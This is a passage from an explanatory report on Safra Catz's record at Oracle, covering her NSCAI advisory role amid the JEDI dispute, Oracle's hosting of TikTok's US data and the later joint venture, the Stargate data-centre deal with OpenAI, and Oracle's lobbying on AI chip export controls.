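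The most awkward meeting was on 9 September 2019, when Catz chaired the group while Oracle was challenging the Pentagon in court. Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, joined by secure video link and also sent a representative, according to NSCAI's *Working Group on Maintaining Global Leadership in AI Research Summary of Conclusions* (2020). The group concluded that the Pentagon's purchasing system was wrong for AI, a finding that could benefit both companies.

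But the conclusion didn't favour either side in the JEDI dispute. Oracle wanted several suppliers, and Amazon was the favourite to win a single-supplier contract. The staff summary doesn't mention JEDI or how many suppliers the Pentagon should use. Many people with nothing to sell also thought the Pentagon bought software badly. The staff planned to work out the main purchasing recommendations with McFarland, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, rather than with Catz or Jassy.

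The rivalry between Catz's and Jassy's companies probably made it harder for either of them to insert advice that helped only one company. It did not protect against advice that benefited both, such as a larger federal budget for AI and cloud computing. Horvitz, Moore and Schmidt also had an interest in that larger budget.

Oracle argued for a fairly strict conflict-of-interest standard in its own lawsuit, claiming that seven weeks of planning by one employee with ties to Amazon were enough to taint JEDI. Catz spent more than two years advising on how the Pentagon should adopt AI while she ran a company that wanted its business. The comparison is imperfect, since JEDI was a single purchase with one winner and the commission gave general advice that Congress and the Pentagon were free to ignore. The courts also rejected Oracle's argument, after an investigation found that the employee's ties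 had not affected the competition. Nobody is known to have investigated the commission in the same way. The case against Catz therefore rests on her position and the timing, and there is no evidence that she changed a recommendation to benefit Oracle.

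## What did Oracle do in US-China technology competition under Catz?

Oracle took part in the rivalry with China mainly as a supplier. Under Catz, it took on the job of keeping TikTok's American data away from the app's Chinese owner, and it agreed to supply OpenAI with more than $300 billion of computing. It also campaigned against export rules that would have limited its sales abroad. Catz spoke publicly about TikTok and the demand for AI computing, while Ken Glueck, an executive vice president who worked in the chief executive's office, made the company's arguments on export controls.

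### TikTok

TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is a Chinese company, and Chinese law requires companies to help the state's intelligence services. American officials worried that the Chinese government could obtain data about TikTok's American users, and that it could press ByteDance to adjust the app's video recommendations to promote some subjects and bury others. There was some evidence for the first worry. In December 2022, ByteDance admitted that employees had obtained data on American journalists while looking for the source of leaks. A slight change to the recommendations would be much harder to detect from outside.

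In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business and threatened to ban the app. ByteDance turned down Microsoft's offer and chose Oracle, which would host the American data and inspect the app's code. Under the plan, Oracle would own 12.5% of a new company called TikTok Global, and Walmart 7.5%. Trump endorsed the deal that September, while Catz was still a member of the NSCAI.

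ByteDance then said publicly that it would keep the other 80%, while Oracle said ByteDance would own nothing. China had just added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, so Beijing could block the transfer of TikTok's most valuable technology. American judges suspended the ban, which removed the pressure to finish the deal, and President Biden withdrew the order behind the ban in June 2021.

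The hosting plan went ahead without the sale. By mid-2022 TikTok was sending its American traffic through Oracle's cloud as part of Project Texas. ByteDance offered to store the data in the United States, set up an independent board and let American officials examine the code (Fortune, 2026).

Catz described the safeguards in a 2024 interview with Nikkei Asia, which TechSpot summarised. She said all of TikTok's data on US citizens was in Oracle's cloud, behind "gateways that we monitor so the data cannot be taken out", and that Oracle had "hundreds of people" checking that TikTok's code did what it should. She said Oracle won the contract, reportedly worth $1 billion, because of its experience in national security and its commitment to protecting American data.

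Her description deals better with the data than with the algorithm. A monitored gateway can stop someone from copying records to China, but a recommendation algorithm learns which videos to show from users' behaviour, so engineers could read all of its code and still not know what it had learned to favour. According to TechSpot, Forbes had described Oracle's relationship with ByteDance as "untrusting and adversarial", with Oracle treating its customer like a counterintelligence target. That distrust may have been uncomfortable for both companies, but it was probably appropriate given Oracle's role as inspector.

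Congress was not satisfied with Project Texas. In April 2024 it passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control by a deadline, after which companies such as Oracle could not legally host the app. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. After returning to office, Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing it while his administration arranged a sale.

The TikTok joint venture began work in January 2026, four months after Catz stepped down as chief executive. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each own 15%, and ByteDance has kept 19.9%, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold nearly a third, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). ByteDance and its investors therefore still own about half, and several of those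 investors are American firms.

Oracle stores the American data and the algorithm on its cloud and helps review the source code. It also audits whether the venture obeys the national security terms. The venture retrains the algorithm on American data and decides what content to remove, while TikTok's global business keeps e-commerce, advertising and marketing. Glueck and TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, sit on the venture's seven-member board.

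This gives Oracle an awkward combination of roles. If its auditors found a serious breach, they would be reporting on a company that Oracle partly owns and that pays it for hosting. Outside experts must also certify the venture's cybersecurity, which should help, but the arrangement still depends heavily on Oracle's willingness to report bad news.

Fortune considers the venture largely a return to Project Texas with different owners, and notes that ByteDance will keep earning substantial revenue from it. Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It's Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025) argues that the deal significantly worsened the problems for which TikTok was most criticized. In August 2026, however, the White House lifted its ban on TikTok on federal devices, and the Justice Department said the American business now operated independently of ByteDance, according to The Straits Times'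 *TikTok ban lifted from US government devices* (2026).

Catz also argued against slowing AI down in the Nikkei interview. She said government officials had asked her how to do it, but "I'm not getting that from companies and I'm not getting that from individuals". She expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed and thought that people who passed up such leaps in technology often "get passed by". On privacy, she said that existing rights still applied and that voters could change the rules if dissatisfied. These are her own words rather than a committee's, though Oracle was by then selling a lot of computing to AI companies.

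### Stargate

Oracle's largest AI commitment under Catz was to Stargate, a programme to build data centres for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes Stargate as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion in the United States over four years, including $100 billion immediately. The first investors were OpenAI, Oracle, MGX and the Japanese group SoftBank. SoftBank was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations. According to the announcement, Stargate would "secure American leadership in AI" and give the country a strategic capability to protect itself and its allies.

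The headline sum was an intention, and Oracle did not yet have a large contract for it. In March 2025 Ellison told analysts that he expected the first one "fairly soon", according to Fortune (2025). Catz called Oracle's backlog, the revenue it had yet to earn from signed contracts, "enormous". When an analyst asked her in June how much of the company's expected growth depended on Stargate, she replied that it was "still in formation", according to MarketBeat's *Oracle Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

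On the same call, Catz said Oracle was turning customers away or scheduling them for later because it could not supply enough computing, a situation it had "not seen in our history". The company had spent $21.2 billion on equipment and other capital in the fiscal year that ended in May 2025, slightly more than its operations brought in. She forecast more than $25 billion for the next year and warned that this might be too low. But she presented the spending as safe because it followed demand. Barchart quotes her as saying "we don't build, unless we've got orders".

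The big order came in July, when OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) announced an agreement to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity beyond the first site in Abilene, Texas. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI (2025) later valued the partnership at more than $300 billion over five years. By then OpenAI was using the name Stargate for all its data centre projects, including some with other suppliers, rather than for a single company.

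Several businesses share the work and the risk. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe puts up the buildings. Oracle rents them, fills them with Nvidia chips and runs them as a cloud service, and OpenAI rents the computing. Oracle also relies on outside developers in New Mexico and Wisconsin. Because of this arrangement, Catz could tell investors that the vast majority of Oracle's capital spending went on equipment rather than land or buildings. The arrangement also commits Oracle to years of rent on sites used mainly by one customer.

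Oracle's backlog rose from $138 billion at the end of May to $455 billion at the end of August. The OpenAI contract probably accounts for most of that increase, although Catz said only that Oracle had signed four multibillion-dollar contracts with three customers. In results published on 9 September (Oracle 2025), she called the quarter "astonishing" and forecast that annual revenue from cloud infrastructure would reach $144 billion within five years, up from $10.2 billion the year before. Oracle also raised its spending forecast for the year to about $35 billion, according to AllMind's *ORCL Q1 2026 Earnings Call*.

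Catz stepped down on 22 September. The next day, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more sites, including three with Oracle in Texas, New Mexico and the Midwest. When she left, planning, contracting and construction had progressed to very different degrees.

| Stage | Position in late September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Announced | $500 billion and 10 gigawatts in total, with sites for nearly 7 gigawatts |
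| Contracted with Oracle | Up to 4.5 gigawatts, worth more than $300 billion over five years |
| Built | Two of eight buildings running at Abilene, a campus planned for 1.2 gigawatts |

Oracle has built much more since then. It delivered 131,000 AI chips at Abilene in the quarter that ended in August 2026, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*. In November Oracle said the campus was nearly complete and that OpenAI had trained its Astra-6 model there. So the project has already contributed to America's lead in AI, which was part of the original promise.

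The cost has also grown well beyond Catz's forecasts. Oracle (2026) reported that its operations brought in $32 billion in the fiscal year to May 2026, but that capital spending left it $23.7 billion short. That implies capital spending of almost $56 billion, more than twice her June 2025 forecast. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* reports that Oracle spent $28.45 billion in the following quarter, though customers' advance payments covered more than a third of this.

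Oracle borrowed heavily to pay for the expansion. According to *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), its debt rose from roughly $90 billion in mid-2025 to $135 billion by November 2026, and S&P cut the company's credit rating in July to one step above junk. Dubitsky is a hostile critic who has long predicted a collapse. He also reports that about 45% of Oracle's $664 billion backlog comes from OpenAI, which was still losing money. Catz was right that Oracle had orders before it built, but the value of those orders depends on whether customers can pay.

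In September 2026 Oracle also told the developer of one of the sites, in New Mexico, that it might delay rent payments because of events outside its control (Peck 2026, *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*). The state's land commissioner had rejected part of the plans. The notice does not cancel the lease, and Oracle says the project is on schedule. In November the company raised another $20 billion in debt and shares and said the OpenAI contract was fully funded (Dina 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). It does not expect to generate more cash than it spends until the second half of its 2028 fiscal year, which begins in December 2027.

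### Export controls

Oracle was building data centres quickly and wanted to sell their computing worldwide. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, not only China. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) describes the rule as a framework for controlling AI models and large clusters of chips. Glueck repeatedly attacked it on Oracle's website while Catz was chief executive.

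In early January, while the rule was still a draft, Glueck (2025), in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, accepted that the government should control the use of AI chips abroad to develop weapons of mass destruction or frontier models that might lead to artificial general intelligence. He objected that the rule also covered ordinary work for banks, hospitals and software companies. He argued that data centres large enough to train a frontier model use too much electricity to be hidden, so the government should find out who controls those and regulate them.

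In February, *America Last?* (Glueck, 2025) criticised the rule's arithmetic. An approved cloud company had to keep at least half of its total AI processing power in the United States. It could put no more than 25% in a middle group of about 143 countries, and no more than 7% in any one of them. Since 25 divided by 7 is about 3.6, Glueck concluded that the rule in effect reduced the 143 countries to three and a half. That is true only if a company fills each country to its limit. It could instead put 1% in each of 25 countries, although smaller sites might be less economical.

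Glueck supported keeping chips from China. He wrote that export controls had helped frustrate Beijing's plans for chipmaking, and that the government should use "all levers of national power" to stop China from getting American AI chips for new frontier models. He objected to limits on everyone else, who he thought would turn to Chinese suppliers. Given Glueck's job, Catz probably knew of this position, but the wording and reasoning are his.

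The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, largely as Glueck had asked, but did not formally replace it. Feith, a former National Security Council official, agrees in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (*AI and the American Dream*, 2026) that there were some good reasons to drop it. But the Biden administration had folded earlier limits on Chinese firms abroad into the same rule. Feith believes that for months afterwards Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia could buy servers full of Nvidia's best chips. The Commerce Department clarified on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

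Export controls traditionally apply when a chip crosses a border, but a Chinese company can rent time on a chip in Malaysia or Virginia and use it over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before the Senate in June 2026, was meant to close this gap.

In *How we win*, published a little over eight months after Catz stepped down, Glueck (2026) argued that the bill would hand a large part of the world market to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. He wrote that America led in chips and models by only months, and that customers would settle for Chinese technology that was "good enough". Huawei had won much of the world's 5G business with low prices and state-backed finance, and its customers then found it too expensive to switch. He expected the same to happen in AI unless American companies reached a large scale first.

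Glueck also thought the bill was far too broad. By his reading, it prohibited every kind of cloud service, however harmless, for Chinese customers and even for other customers that employed a Chinese national. It would block a Chinese-owned company's subsidiary in Singapore but allow the same customer to do the same work in Shenzhen. He estimated that the bill would close off 30 to 45% of the global market, but didn't show how he reached that figure. He wanted controls limited to foreign militaries, intelligence services, sanctioned organisations and smuggling networks.

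Feith described the same bill much more narrowly, as a way to stop adversaries from renting chips they are not allowed to buy. He told the senators that China gets most of the strategic benefit from these deals even though the chips stay outside the country. He also doubted that Huawei could fill the gap. He cited estimates from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. With so few chips, Huawei could hardly supply China's own AI companies, let alone a third of the world. Glueck's warning is more plausible over a longer period, since early sales could pay for better chips later.

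Glueck argued in 2025 that cloud companies know where their chips are and how customers use them, but this does not fully answer Feith. Oracle's task with TikTok is to stop data from leaving its cloud, whereas a Chinese company that rents chips to train a model expects to take the finished model away. Even a careful cloud company would therefore be helping the Chinese company. Monitoring could still catch a banned customer or an obviously dangerous project.

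Oracle also had money at stake. TikTok was a major customer, and on the June 2025 earnings call Ellison boasted of a "gigantic contract" to host Temu, the shopping app of a company founded in China. Oracle could have lost business of this kind under a bill as broad as the one Glueck described, though neither contract proves that he was wrong.

The government has since regulated renting without waiting for the bill. A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule covers powerful chips and large amounts of computing, so it avoids some of what Glueck disliked in the bill. But it also applies to ordinary Chinese businesses, which he wanted to leave alone.

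Glueck called for "targeted" controls, the same word the NSCAI used in 2021, and the commissioners shared his fear that broad controls would hurt American innovation. But they also wanted to slow the growth of rivals' technology industries, which is closer to Feith's aim. They wrote before the October 2022 ban on selling advanced chips to China, when Chinese companies could still buy most of what they now have to rent. Their advice therefore doesn't settle whether the government should restrict renting, and Catz's 2021 vote for that advice is not evidence that she agreed with Glueck in 2026.
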